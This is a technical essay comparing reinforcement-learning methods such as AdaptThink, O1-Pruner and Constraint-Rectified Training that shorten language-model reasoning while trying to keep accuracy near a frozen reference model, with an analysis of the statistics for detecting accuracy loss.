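Skipping comes out ahead by 0.01 in every row, so training makes it more likely. If the model learns to skip every time, its accuracy on this problem will be 86%. This is four points below the copy's accuracy in the second row, although the original constraint allowed no loss. If skipping were only 84% accurate, reasoning would come out ahead by 0.01. The two tie when skipping loses five percentage points of accuracy, so δ sets how much accuracy can be lost on a problem before training stops favoring skipping.

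Zhang and colleagues describe the effect differently. They argue that training favours skipping only if the accuracy of skipping, plus δ, exceeds both the model's current accuracy when it reasons and the copy's accuracy. To check this, let p be the probability of skipping, N the accuracy when skipping and T the accuracy when reasoning. The expected reward is

p · (δ + N) + (1 − p) · T − Acc_ref(x)

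and its slope in p is δ + N − T. Skipping therefore becomes more likely whenever N + δ exceeds T, which is the comparison with current reasoning. The comparison with the copy plays no part.

The two accounts differ only when the model's reasoning has become less accurate than the copy's, which is when a safeguard is most needed. Suppose the copy solves a problem 80% of the time, but the trained model now solves it only 30% of the time, whether it reasons or skips. Under Zhang and colleagues' condition, training should not favour skipping, since 30% plus the 5-point bonus for skipping is far below 80%. But the average advantage is −0.45 for skipping and −0.50 for reasoning, so the update penalises reasoning more. Because the two probabilities sum to one, skipping becomes more likely.

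AdaptThink's reward does imply a weaker floor on accuracy. The copy almost never skips thinking, so the policy starts with an average reward of about zero. If the average on the training problems is still at least zero at the end, accuracy can have fallen by at most δ times the share of responses that skip, and so by no more than five points. This floor depends on training starting from the copy and on the reward for skipping never exceeding δ. It would hold even if the reward didn't subtract the copy's accuracy.

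By the same reasoning, O1-Pruner has almost no protection against accuracy loss, because its length term has no limit. Halving the length of every response offsets a 50-percentage-point drop in accuracy when λ = 2, and a 25-point drop when λ = 4.

A fixed weight is reasonable when a developer wants to trade accuracy against length at a set rate. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which decides when a model should stop reasoning, presents its λ as the gain in accuracy needed to justify one more token. But "no less accurate than before" sounds like a strict requirement, and a developer who reads only the formal constraint could easily believe that training enforces it.

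### Where the copy still has an effect

A good baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, which training computes from a limited number of rollouts. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, the raw accuracy reward pushes up nearly every response by 1, and the useful signal is the small difference left after these pushes cancel. Subtracting 0.9 leaves +0.1 for a correct response and −0.9 for a wrong one. Sixteen samples per problem give only a rough estimate of the copy's accuracy, but an error in the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. AdaptThink's training set has about 40,000 problems, so this baseline requires about 640,000 responses from the copy. The average reward of the current rollouts, which GRPO uses, would reduce variance similarly without the extra sampling and would keep up as the policy changes.

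In a real run, a baseline affects more than noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that baselines which reduce variance equally can still lead to very different learning. This can change where a run ends up, but it is no reason to expect the run to end with higher accuracy than the copy.

The clipped loss limits the incentive to raise the probability of a response with a positive reward or lower that of a response with a negative one. The copy's accuracy helps determine the reward's sign. In O1-Pruner with λ = 2, a wrong response half as long as the copy's average earns +0.5 if the copy's accuracy is 25%, and −0.5 if it is 75%. Without clipping, this shift in reward cancels across all the responses to the prompt. Clipping removes some responses from the sum but not others, so the shift no longer cancels exactly.

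*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that, under a somewhat different clipping rule, lowering all rewards by a constant acts like a soft KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving too far from the one that generated the data. In O1-Pruner, the copy generates the data, so clipping is also measured from the copy, whereas standard PPO measures it from a recent version of the policy.

The clipping could restrain the model considerably, because the ratio in the loss, as Luo and colleagues write it, covers the whole response. With the common clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2, the loss stops rewarding further increases in the probability of a good 900-token response once that probability is 20% above the copy's, an average increase of only 0.02% per token. But the clipping restrains probabilities, and its limits are the same whether accuracy is rising or falling.

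The copy's mean length multiplies 1/L(y) in O1-Pruner's reward, so it doesn't cancel. If the copy averages 500 tokens and the response starts at that length, cutting 100 tokens raises the reward by 0.25. If both figures are 5,000, the same cut raises it by only 0.02. This makes the method sensitive to difficulty, since harder problems usually need longer solutions. AdaptThink gives the same reward for skipping thinking on every problem.

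### What the two methods achieved

Luo and colleagues trained Marco-o1-7B on 5,000 problems and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. Mean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8% while mean length fell from 932 tokens to 554. For QwQ-32B, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.3% and responses became 35% shorter. They also varied the weight on Marco-o1:

| | Mean accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
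| Before training | 73.4% | 932 |
| λ = 0 | 74.8% | 527 |
| λ = 1 | 76.0% | 532 |
| λ = 2 | 76.8% | 554 |
| λ = 5 | 76.3% | 656 |

With λ = 0, the reward ignores accuracy, yet accuracy still rose by 1.4 points. Marco-o1's shorter solutions were already more accurate than its longer ones, so learning to imitate them probably helped by itself. The accuracy term raised accuracy by up to two more points, but accuracy didn't fall without it, so this experiment couldn't show whether the term would prevent a loss.

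Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. With δ = 0.05, mean response length fell by 53% and mean accuracy rose by 2.4 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, length fell by 40% and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the smaller model improved from 35.7% to 42.2%, even though its training had covered only mathematics.

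They also tried other values of δ on the smaller model:

| δ | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −32.8% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 | −36.1% |
| 0.02 | +2.9 | −38.6% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53.0% |
| 0.075 | +1.2 | −52.4% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −64.5% |

At δ = 0 the method trains for accuracy alone, which raised it by 5.5 points. The main setting lost about three of those points in exchange for shorter responses, but still finished above the starting model. At δ = 0.1 the loss outweighed the gain on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell 2.7 points below the starting model, although GSM8K was still 3.5 points above it. Zhang and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report by balancing accuracy against length, so the safeguard depended partly on their own judgement.

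Other groups got worse results when they reran O1-Pruner. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered mean accuracy by 1.0 point on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 2.7 on the larger one. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 4.2 and 2.6 points on two Qwen2.5 models. In the same comparison, AdaptThink raised accuracy by 0.9 points on the smaller model and left it unchanged on the larger. Both groups were promoting their own methods and may have tuned O1-Pruner less carefully than its inventors did.

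The most informative rerun is by Wu and colleagues, because they tested two weights on the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.43% | 1,869 | 85.19% | 4,987 |
| λ = 1 | 80.36% | 1,272 | 85.75% | 4,174 |
| λ = 4 | 84.39% | 1,561 | 85.56% | 4,452 |

Both runs had the same formal constraint and the same frozen copy. With λ = 4, GSM8K accuracy ended 0.04 points below the copy's, which is effectively level. With λ = 1, it ended four points below. The weight determined whether the model met the constraint, and the reward did not reveal the failure. At λ = 1, shorter GSM8K answers raised the reward about as much as a 47-point accuracy gain would have, so the reward ended much higher than it started despite the four-point loss.

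A weight that works for one model may also fail for another. When Wu and colleagues used λ = 4 on Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell on all six tests and the mean dropped from 65.8% to 62.7%. Ramirez and colleagues expect this of penalty weights in general, because a weight's effect depends on the scale and shape of the quantities it balances. In one of their examples, searching for the weight that would make half of a network's parameters zero took seven training runs. Checking accuracy during training doesn't fully prevent the drop either. Wu and colleagues' own method does this and still ended at 63.0% on Qwen3-4B.

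## Switching between shortening and repairing: Constraint-Rectified Training

A fixed weight lets accuracy fall whenever the gain in brevity is large enough. Constraint-Rectified Training (CRT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, instead compares the model's accuracy with that of a frozen copy during training. It shortens responses while the model is accurate enough and repairs accuracy when it isn't. CRT takes its switching rule from an older algorithm for control tasks with safety limits.

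### The switching rule

In *CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) consider an agent that should earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more costs within fixed limits. At each step, their algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimization, estimates the costs under the current policy. If every cost is within its limit plus a small allowance η, the algorithm takes one step towards higher reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and takes one step to reduce a cost that exceeds its limit by more than η. The algorithm has no multiplier, and the starting policy doesn't have to satisfy the limits.

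Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the expected gap in reward between CRPO and the best policy that respects the limits, and on CRPO's expected violation of those limits. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so taking a hundred times as many steps cuts them to a tenth. For primal-dual methods, they cite a bound on the reward gap that shrinks equally fast, but a bound on violation that shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), so cutting the violation bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps. These are upper bounds from separate analyses, so CRPO's better guarantee doesn't mean it will do better on every problem.

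The guarantee also rests on conditions that language model training doesn't meet. The proof covers policies stored as a table or as a two-layer network, and it requires accurate estimates of reward and cost at every step. With a network, an extra error remains that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from those that passed the check during training, not to the last policy, which a developer would normally keep.

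Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. A primal-dual method with its best-tuned step size enforced the limits too strongly or too weakly during training and earned less reward. It was also very sensitive to that step size, while CRPO worked over a wide range of η.

### Why multipliers overshoot

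In a primal-dual method, the multiplier keeps growing until accuracy is back at the floor, so it peaks just when the extra pressure is no longer needed. Accuracy then overshoots the floor, and shortening stalls until the multiplier falls.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that this cycling can occur even in a very simple problem. Take two numbers, x and y, where one update tries to raise the product xy by changing x and the other tries to lower it by changing y:

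x ← x + s · y
y ← y − s · x

Here s is the step size, and both updates use the old values of x and y. The solution is x = y = 0, but the pair circles that point, and its distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + s²) at every step. With s = 0.1, one circuit takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%.

Training a language model is more complicated than this, and a KL penalty helps to stabilise the policy. But Li and colleagues point out that standard primal-dual methods generally guarantee convergence only for the average over all steps, while developers deploy the last model. Their "optimistic" update first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses each prediction to compute the real update for the other, so the multiplier reacts earlier. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if the optimiser can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural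 network, they prove that it gets close, with a gap that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

*CSPO* (2026) describes another way to damp the cycle. It keeps the multiplier but scales the correction according to how sharply the constraint value changes with the policy. This scaling reduced overshooting in simulated navigation and locomotion tasks.

Switching can also make training oscillate. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) criticise CRPO because its two kinds of step can pull in opposite directions, so each switch undoes part of the previous step. Their method replaces the hard switch, which CRT keeps, with a soft one that combines the reward and cost gradients. If the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, it first removes the part of each that opposes the other. The method outperformed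 several established methods on simulated control benchmarks.

### One step of CRT

Wu and colleagues replace CRPO's fixed limit with the accuracy of the frozen copy. At each training step, the policy and the copy answer the same batch of problems, and a checker marks both sets of answers. This gives two batch accuracies, Â for the policy and Â_ref for the copy. The rule is then:

- If Â < Â_ref − ε − η, take a step that raises accuracy.
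- Otherwise, take a step that shortens responses.

Here ε is the tolerance and η is the allowance from CRPO. Suppose the policy scores 0.81 on a batch and the copy scores 0.85, with ε = 0.02 and η = 0.01. The policy is below the required 0.85 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.82, so this step raises accuracy. At 0.83, the step would have shortened responses, even though the policy would still have been two points worse than the copy. Only the sum of ε and η matters to the rule, so a tolerance of three points with no allowance would produce the same training.

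Because both models answer the same problems, an unusually hard batch lowers both accuracies. Under a fixed threshold, such a batch could trigger a repair the model doesn't need. The comparison is still noisy, so chance variation between batches can flip the decision.

The shortening step ignores correctness, so a short wrong answer is encouraged as much as a correct answer of the same length. For each problem, Wu and colleagues take a response's length, subtract the mean length of the current policy's responses, divide by their standard deviation, and map the result to the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference in length. If a problem has two answers of 500 and 510 tokens, they get 0.27 and 0.73, and so would answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens. This resembles the normalisation that Lee and colleagues blamed for length collapse under GRPO.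 CRT's only protection against such a collapse is the switch between shortening and repairing.

When the switch works, it determines the relative weight of accuracy and length, which a developer has to choose in O1-Pruner and AdaptThink. Suppose that, near the floor, each shortening step lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and each repair step raises it by 0.1. Two of every three steps must then be repair steps to keep accuracy at the floor. Over many steps, this is like following a weighted sum of the two objectives with twice as much weight on accuracy. If shortening later becomes more damaging, repair steps become more frequent and the weight on accuracy rises.

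### The second stage

Eventually the responses stop getting shorter. Wu and colleagues then freeze the model they have reached and use it as a second reference policy, this time for length. The second stage maximises accuracy, subject to

average normalised length ≤ average for the first-stage model + δ

where δ is another small tolerance. The original copy plays no part in this stage, because accuracy is now the objective. Taking the limit from the first-stage model also means that nobody has to choose a token budget.

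For this limit, Wu and colleagues fix the normalisation means and standard deviations using responses from the first-stage model. If these statistics still came from the current policy, its responses would always be of about average length, and the limit couldn't detect that they had doubled.

Because length is converted to a score between 0 and 1, the limit barely distinguishes long answers from enormous ones. Suppose the first-stage model's answers to a problem average 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 200. An answer of 1,600 tokens then scores 0.95, and one of 10,000 tokens scores 1.00. A few enormous answers would barely affect the average score, although there is no sign of this in the results.

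### Results on DeepSeek-1.5B

Wu and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, on about 15,000 problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Each batch had 128 problems, and the model gave 16 answers to each problem in both training and testing. Four further tests measured whether the results carried over to other mathematics problems. The smaller model did well:

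| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.43% | 84.64% | 1,869 | 1,172 |
| MATH-500 | 85.19% | 86.06% | 4,987 | 3,826 |
| SAT Math | 89.84% | 93.16% | 1,373 | 1,582 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.84% | 74.38% | 8,634 | 6,934 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.42% | 28.54% | 14,044 | 12,674 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.25% | 13.63% | 15,527 | 13,956 |

On GSM8K and MATH-500, mean length fell by 27% and accuracy rose slightly. O1-Pruner with its better weight also roughly maintained accuracy on these two tests, but it used 3,007 tokens on average, compared with 2,499 for CRT. On the other four tests, length fell by only 11% on average, and answers to the SAT problems became 15% longer. Only AIME accuracy fell, by nine correct answers out of 480 (16 answers to each of 30 problems), which could easily be chance.

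Because an average can hide losses on particular problems, Wu and colleagues checked how accuracy had changed on each GSM8K problem whose answers had become shorter. They compared CRT with ThinkPrune-1k, which trains the model under a cap of 1,000 tokens, and with ACPO, another method with a length-aware reward.

| | Accuracy fell | Unchanged | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune-1k | 34.0% | 46.1% | 19.9% |
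| ACPO | 28.7% | 51.1% | 20.2% |
| CRT | 20.0% | 55.6% | 24.4% |

CRT lowered accuracy on a fifth of the problems, fewer than the other two methods did. Some of that is probably chance, because one extra mistake in 16 answers is enough to lower a problem's accuracy. Sampling the untrained model twice would show how much, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison. On SAT Math, accuracy fell on 12.5% of the shortened problems under CRT and on 37.5% under ThinkPrune-1k. The SAT evidence is weak because CRT's percentages would fit a sample of only 16 problems.

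To see what each part of the method contributed, Wu and colleagues trained one version with only the first stage, for the same number of steps, and another with a primal-dual method in place of the switch:

| | GSM8K and MATH-500, mean accuracy | Tokens | Other four tests, mean accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.81% | 3,428 | 50.84% | 9,895 |
| CRT, both stages | 85.35% | 2,499 | 52.43% | 8,786 |
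| CRT, first stage only | 84.52% | 2,550 | 52.03% | 8,613 |
| Primal-dual | 82.28% | 2,461 | 50.10% | 8,607 |

The first stage alone nearly preserved accuracy, and the second stage added 0.8 points on the tests closest to the training data. The primal-dual version fell to 79.24% on GSM8K, more than five points below the untrained model, although it held steady on MATH-500. It is fairest to compare it with the first-stage switching version, since neither ends with a repair stage, and the switching version scores 2.2 points higher at a similar length. But the comparison covers only one primal-dual configuration on one model. Wu and colleagues don't say what step size they used or how many they tried, whereas Xu and colleagues tuned the primal-dual method before comparing it with CRPO.

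Wu and colleagues also argue that CRT makes reasoning less repetitive. Repetitive text compresses well, so they ran the answers to GSM8K through a standard compression program and divided the compressed size by the original size. The ratio rose from 0.356 before training to 0.423 after CRT. Shortening alone would raise the ratio somewhat, because a compression program finds fewer repeats in a shorter text. ThinkPrune-1k controls for length, since its answers were about as long as CRT's, and its ratio was lower, at 0.388.

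Users can choose how much reasoning a model shows by selecting among versions saved during training. In one GSM8K example, the answer shrank from 579 tokens at step 10 to 268 at step 50 and 134 at step 110, and was correct each time. Wu and colleagues describe this as control over length with "correctness guarantees", but their per-problem figures show that correctness isn't guaranteed for any individual answer.

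### Results on Qwen3-4B

The larger model became less accurate on all six tests:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.20% | 90.20% | −2.00 |
| MATH-500 | 85.62% | 82.94% | −2.68 |
| SAT Math | 99.02% | 98.83% | −0.19 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.38% | 64.06% | −5.32 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.38% | 20.21% | −4.17 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.00% | 21.69% | −2.31 |

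Mean accuracy fell from 65.77% to 62.99%, while mean answer length fell by 45%. Lower accuracy on AMC and AIME doesn't necessarily mean the constraint failed, because those problems were not in the training set. But GSM8K and MATH-500 come from the same sources as the training problems, and the model lost an average of 2.3 points on them. On GSM8K, its answers were only 88 tokens shorter on average.

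Qwen3-4B probably had less to cut, since its answers to GSM8K problems averaged 310 tokens before training, compared with 1,869 for the DeepSeek model. Even so, a working floor should have switched training to repair as soon as shortening began to reduce accuracy.

There are several possible reasons why it didn't. The tolerance and the allowance together may have been large enough to permit the loss. The model may have kept its accuracy on the training problems, where CRT measured it, but lost some on new ones. Noise in the batch accuracies may also have allowed too many shortening steps. Wu and colleagues don't publish the values of ε, η or δ, or the training accuracies of the policy and the copy for this model, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

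### A score that trades accuracy for length

Wu and colleagues nevertheless rank CRT first on Qwen3-4B, using the Accuracy-Efficiency Score that Luo and colleagues introduced with O1-Pruner. Let ΔL be the fraction by which responses became shorter and ΔA the relative change in accuracy. The score is:

- ΔL + 3 · ΔA, if accuracy rose or stayed the same
- ΔL − γ · |ΔA|, if accuracy fell

γ is 5 in the usual version and 10 in a stricter one. For CRT on Qwen3-4B, ΔL is 0.449 and ΔA is −2.78 / 65.77, or −0.042. The usual score is therefore 0.449 − 5 · 0.042, or about 0.24, compared with zero for an untrained model.

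| Qwen3-4B | Mean accuracy | Mean tokens | Score, γ = 5 | Score, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.77% | 2,473 | 0 | 0 |
| ThinkPrune-500 | 64.96% | 2,110 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ThinkPrune-1k | 64.46% | 2,007 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| ACPO | 63.12% | 1,676 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| CRT | 62.99% | 1,361 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| O1-Pruner, λ = 4 | 62.66% | 1,394 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| ShorterBetter | 61.22% | 1,343 | 0.11 | −0.23 |

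With γ = 5, shortening responses by 45% offsets a loss of up to 5.9 points of accuracy on this model. With γ = 10, the same shortening offsets just under three points, and CRT lost 2.8, so its lead on the stricter score is very small. If γ were 10.2, ThinkPrune-500 would rank first, and at 10.7 CRT would rank below the untrained model.

The score is itself a fixed penalty. A relative constraint that let mean accuracy on the six tests fall by at most one point would rank the models quite differently. The floor would be 64.77%, and ThinkPrune-500 is the only trained model in the table that reaches it. ThinkPrune-500 shortened responses by only 15%, but a developer who had to meet this constraint would have to choose it over CRT.

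The score also favours savings on hard problems, because it uses the mean number of tokens across tests and tests with long answers dominate that mean. AIME and OlympiadBench account for 72% of the tokens that CRT saved on Qwen3-4B, and the model answers most of those problems incorrectly with or without CRT.

### Are thresholds and multipliers really fragile?

Wu and colleagues present the frozen copy as a replacement for fragile accuracy thresholds, but they never run CRT with a threshold. A direct test would keep everything else the same and replace Â_ref with fixed values such as 75%, 85% and 95%. Without this test, their case against thresholds relies on the argument about feasibility and slack.

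The closest experiment is by Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus λ for each token. Here the multiplier weights length, so it rises when accuracy is above the standard and falls when accuracy is below it:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size · (accuracy − 0.62))

The accuracy threshold of 0.62 was the model's accuracy on the first training batch, before any training, so the method uses a relative constraint with zero tolerance and a baseline that is measured once and stored. The method cut tokens by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than four points. With a fixed λ, the model collapsed after about 100 steps.

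Su and Cardie then changed the stored value. Shortening stalled at 0.7, and the model collapsed at 0.5. The update rule explains both failures. λ starts at 0.001 and the main step size is also 0.001, so if accuracy stays at 62%, a stored value of 0.7 removes the length penalty within 13 steps, while 0.5 doubles it within nine steps and keeps raising it. Errors of 8 and 12 points were enough to spoil training, which supports Wu and colleagues' view.

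However, some of that fragility comes from the multiplier. Under a hard switch, a threshold of 0.5 would let accuracy fall to about 50% and then start repairing it, which is bad but predictable, and pressure wouldn't build up in this way. PALU, the fixed-threshold method by Gao and colleagues, uses a switch, and it worked well. They chose it over a multiplier because they considered continuous updates impractical for language models, as such updates require carefully tuned learning rates and long runs.

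The evidence on multipliers is mixed. Su and Cardie found that the step size mattered a great deal. If accuracy is ten points below the standard, a step size of 0.01 removes the initial penalty in one step, while 0.0001 takes 100 steps. In their tests, λ adjusted too late with the small step size, and the model collapsed. With the large one, λ fluctuated because each accuracy estimate came from a batch of only 64 problems, but the model did not collapse because λ kept returning to zero.

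Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had much less trouble in *LACONIC*. They reversed the problem, maximising accuracy while using a multiplier to keep average length within a token budget. Step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave similar results on the same DeepScaleR model, although they also lowered the multiplier's cap for the largest step size. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model's mean response length on four mathematics tests fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%.

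How Liu and colleagues penalised length mattered more. When they penalised every extra token, responses shrank to almost nothing early in training. They fixed this by penalising only tokens beyond the budget, so that shortening a response already within the budget doesn't increase its reward. They also cap the multiplier so that a long correct answer always gets a higher reward than a short wrong one. Wu and colleagues' primal-dual version uses a normalised length that rewards shorter answers however short they already are. The length measure may therefore have contributed as much as the multiplier to its poor result on GSM8K. LACONIC doesn't protect accuracy directly, though. When Liu and colleagues lowered the budget to 1,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 47.1%.

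Other methods also make the pressure to shorten responses depend on accuracy, but without using a frozen copy. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the length penalty is zero while accuracy on a group of responses is below a fixed threshold, and grows as accuracy improves beyond it. *AALC* (2025) compares accuracy on a validation set with a target that changes during training, and phases the length reward in smoothly instead of switching it on. In both methods, someone still has to choose the threshold or the target.

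No independent group appears to have published a replication of CRT. A later paper on the method, *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Budgets via Constraint-Rectified Training*, keeps the frozen copy and the two stages, and reports better trade-offs between accuracy and length on several models. Its abstract no longer mentions fragile thresholds and instead criticises fixed token budgets and rewards that mix correctness with length. These are closer to the methods that Wu and colleagues compared with CRT.

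## Measuring whether the model has fallen below its baseline

CRT chooses between shortening and repairing by comparing two accuracies, each estimated from a single batch of problems. If the policy scores two points below the frozen copy, it may have become worse, or the difference may be due to chance. How often chance leads to the wrong choice depends on the batch size, the number of rollouts, and whether the baseline is a fixed score or the copy's results on the same prompts.

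### Hard prompts and unlucky rollouts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates two sources of error in a measured accuracy. Prompts differ in difficulty, so a batch that happens to contain many hard ones gives a low score. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so the model may fail a problem it usually solves.

Let x be the probability that the model solves a particular prompt. With n prompts and K rollouts for each, the standard error of the measured accuracy (the typical size of its error) is

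√[(V + W/K) / n]

V is the variance of x from prompt to prompt. W is the average of x(1 − x), the variance of a single rollout's result on a given prompt. Extra rollouts reduce only the second term.

If the policy and the copy answer the same prompts, a developer can subtract the copy's score from the policy's on each prompt and average the differences. The standard error of that average is

√[(D + W/K + W_ref/K) / n]

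V drops out because a hard prompt lowers both models' scores. D is the variance, across prompts, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. It is zero if every prompt is exactly as hard for the policy as for the copy. However, the copy's rollouts add a noise term, W_ref/K.

### A batch of 128 prompts

Suppose a model always solves 70% of prompts and solves the other 30% half the time, so its accuracy is 85%. Then V is 0.0525 and W is 0.075. Suppose also that the policy and the copy are equally good on every prompt. The safeguard raises an alarm when the policy's measured accuracy is more than two points below the standard. The standard for the fixed threshold is the true 85%.

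| Standard | Rollouts per prompt | Standard error (points) | False alarms | Missed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 | 3.2 | 26% | 28% |
| Sampled copy | 1 | 3.4 | 28% | 28% |
| Fixed threshold | 16 | 2.1 | 17% | 22% |
| Sampled copy | 16 | 0.86 | 1% | 2% |

The last column shows how often the safeguard fails to trigger after a real loss of four points. In this example, the loss occurs because the policy now solves the harder prompts 37% of the time instead of 50%.

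The 16-rollout rows match the batches that Wu and colleagues used for CRT, although their algorithm as printed compares one response per prompt. With one rollout, comparing with the copy is no better than using the fixed threshold in this example, and both safeguards are wrong more than a quarter of the time. With 16, the fixed threshold's accuracy still depends on which prompts happen to be in the batch, while the comparison with the copy is fairly reliable.

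Treating all 2,048 answers as independent would understate the first problem, giving the fixed threshold a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 2.1. Miller warns against this pooling because 16 answers to one prompt give little information about how hard the other prompts are.

If the same prompts are hard for both models, the relative comparison is steadier whenever W_ref/K is smaller than V. In the example, two rollouts per prompt are enough. If the model solved every prompt 85% of the time, V would be zero and a correctly chosen threshold would always be steadier.

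Training can also change which prompts the model solves. Suppose the policy now solves half of the harder prompts 70% of the time and the other half 30%. Its accuracy is still 85%, but D is 0.012 and the standard error with 16 rollouts rises from 0.86 to 1.3 points. More rollouts could not bring it below 0.97 points. With unlimited rollouts and an equal spread of difficulty for both models, the copy is the steadier standard only if the correlation between their chances of success is above one half. The correlation starts at 1 because the policy starts out identical to its copy, but a long run may reduce it.

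*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Averaging over several answers per question reduced it much further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison of two models has a standard error of 6 points if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Pairing the questions reduces it to 4 points, and averaging as well reduces it to 1 or 2.

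The gain should be larger for closely related models. Wang examined two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The part of the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the part from variation in the answers. That suggests D is small when two models come from the same recent checkpoint, as a policy and its reference usually do.

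### Sampling the copy in advance

A developer who stores the copy's answers before training can collect more of them. With M stored answers per prompt, the copy contributes W_ref/M to the variance instead of W_ref/K. In the example, when the policy gives 16 answers per prompt, storing 64 of the copy's answers reduces the standard error from 0.86 to 0.68 points, and storing unlimited answers would reduce it to 0.61. If the policy gives only one answer per prompt, the standard error would be 2.4 points even with unlimited stored answers.

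The developer must keep the copy's score on each prompt separately. If the developer stores only the copy's overall accuracy, V adds to the error again, because the baseline no longer drops when a batch is hard. The safeguard then has the same 2.1-point standard error as any fixed threshold.

Su and Cardie's stored accuracy came from one batch of 64 problems, so its standard error could have been as large as six points, depending on how many answers they sampled. An error of eight points was enough to stall shortening, so an unlucky first batch could plausibly spoil a run.

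Stored answers also carry the same sampling errors throughout training. If the copy happened to answer a prompt unusually well, the policy is compared with that inflated standard each time the prompt returns. These errors mostly cancel across thousands of prompts, but fresh samples would be safer for a small set of prompts that the developer reuses.

### Showing that a loss is small

If a test finds no clear loss, the policy may be as good as the copy, or the test may be too small to tell. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the standard remedy, a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse. Let d be the policy's true accuracy minus the copy's. The developer chooses the tolerance ε in advance and accepts the policy only if the data rule out d ≤ −ε. At 95% confidence, this requires

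measured difference − 1.645 · standard error > −ε

With 128 prompts and 16 rollouts, the subtraction is 1.4 points, so even if both models scored the same, the developer could not rule out a one-point loss. CRT uses the opposite default and keeps shortening unless the measured accuracy falls below the floor. This default is reasonable for a single training step, because the next batch can correct a mistake, but it is a weak basis for deciding to release a model.

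To find how many prompts would show a loss below one point, set 1.645 standard errors equal to one point. With one rollout from each model in the example,

n = 1.645² · 0.15 / 0.01² ≈ 4,060

The 0.15 is the combined rollout variance of the two models. With this many prompts, a model exactly as good as its baseline passes only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The developer needs about 9,270 prompts for such a model to pass 80% of the time.

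With 16 rollouts per prompt from each model, 254 prompts give an even chance of detecting the drop, and 580 give an 80% chance. The even chance still requires about 4,060 answers from each model (254 · 16). More rollouts can make up for fewer prompts here because D is zero. For the policy that has become better at some hard prompts and worse at others, an even chance takes about 560 prompts, slightly more than MATH-500 contains.

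Published claims rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited a sample of claims of "negligible degradation" in compressed models and found none that a reader could check against a criterion set by the claim's author.

The formulas may also understate the error, because they cover only the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Its method includes a check that compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any apparent difference must come from noise, so the developer can see how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

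### Checking many checkpoints

A test at 95% confidence passes a model with an unacceptable loss at most 5% of the time. But training produces many saved versions, or checkpoints, and each test is another chance for an unacceptable one to pass by luck. If a developer tests k unacceptable checkpoints, each with error probability δ, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as kδ. For 20 checkpoints and δ = 5%, that limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent, the probability would be 64%.

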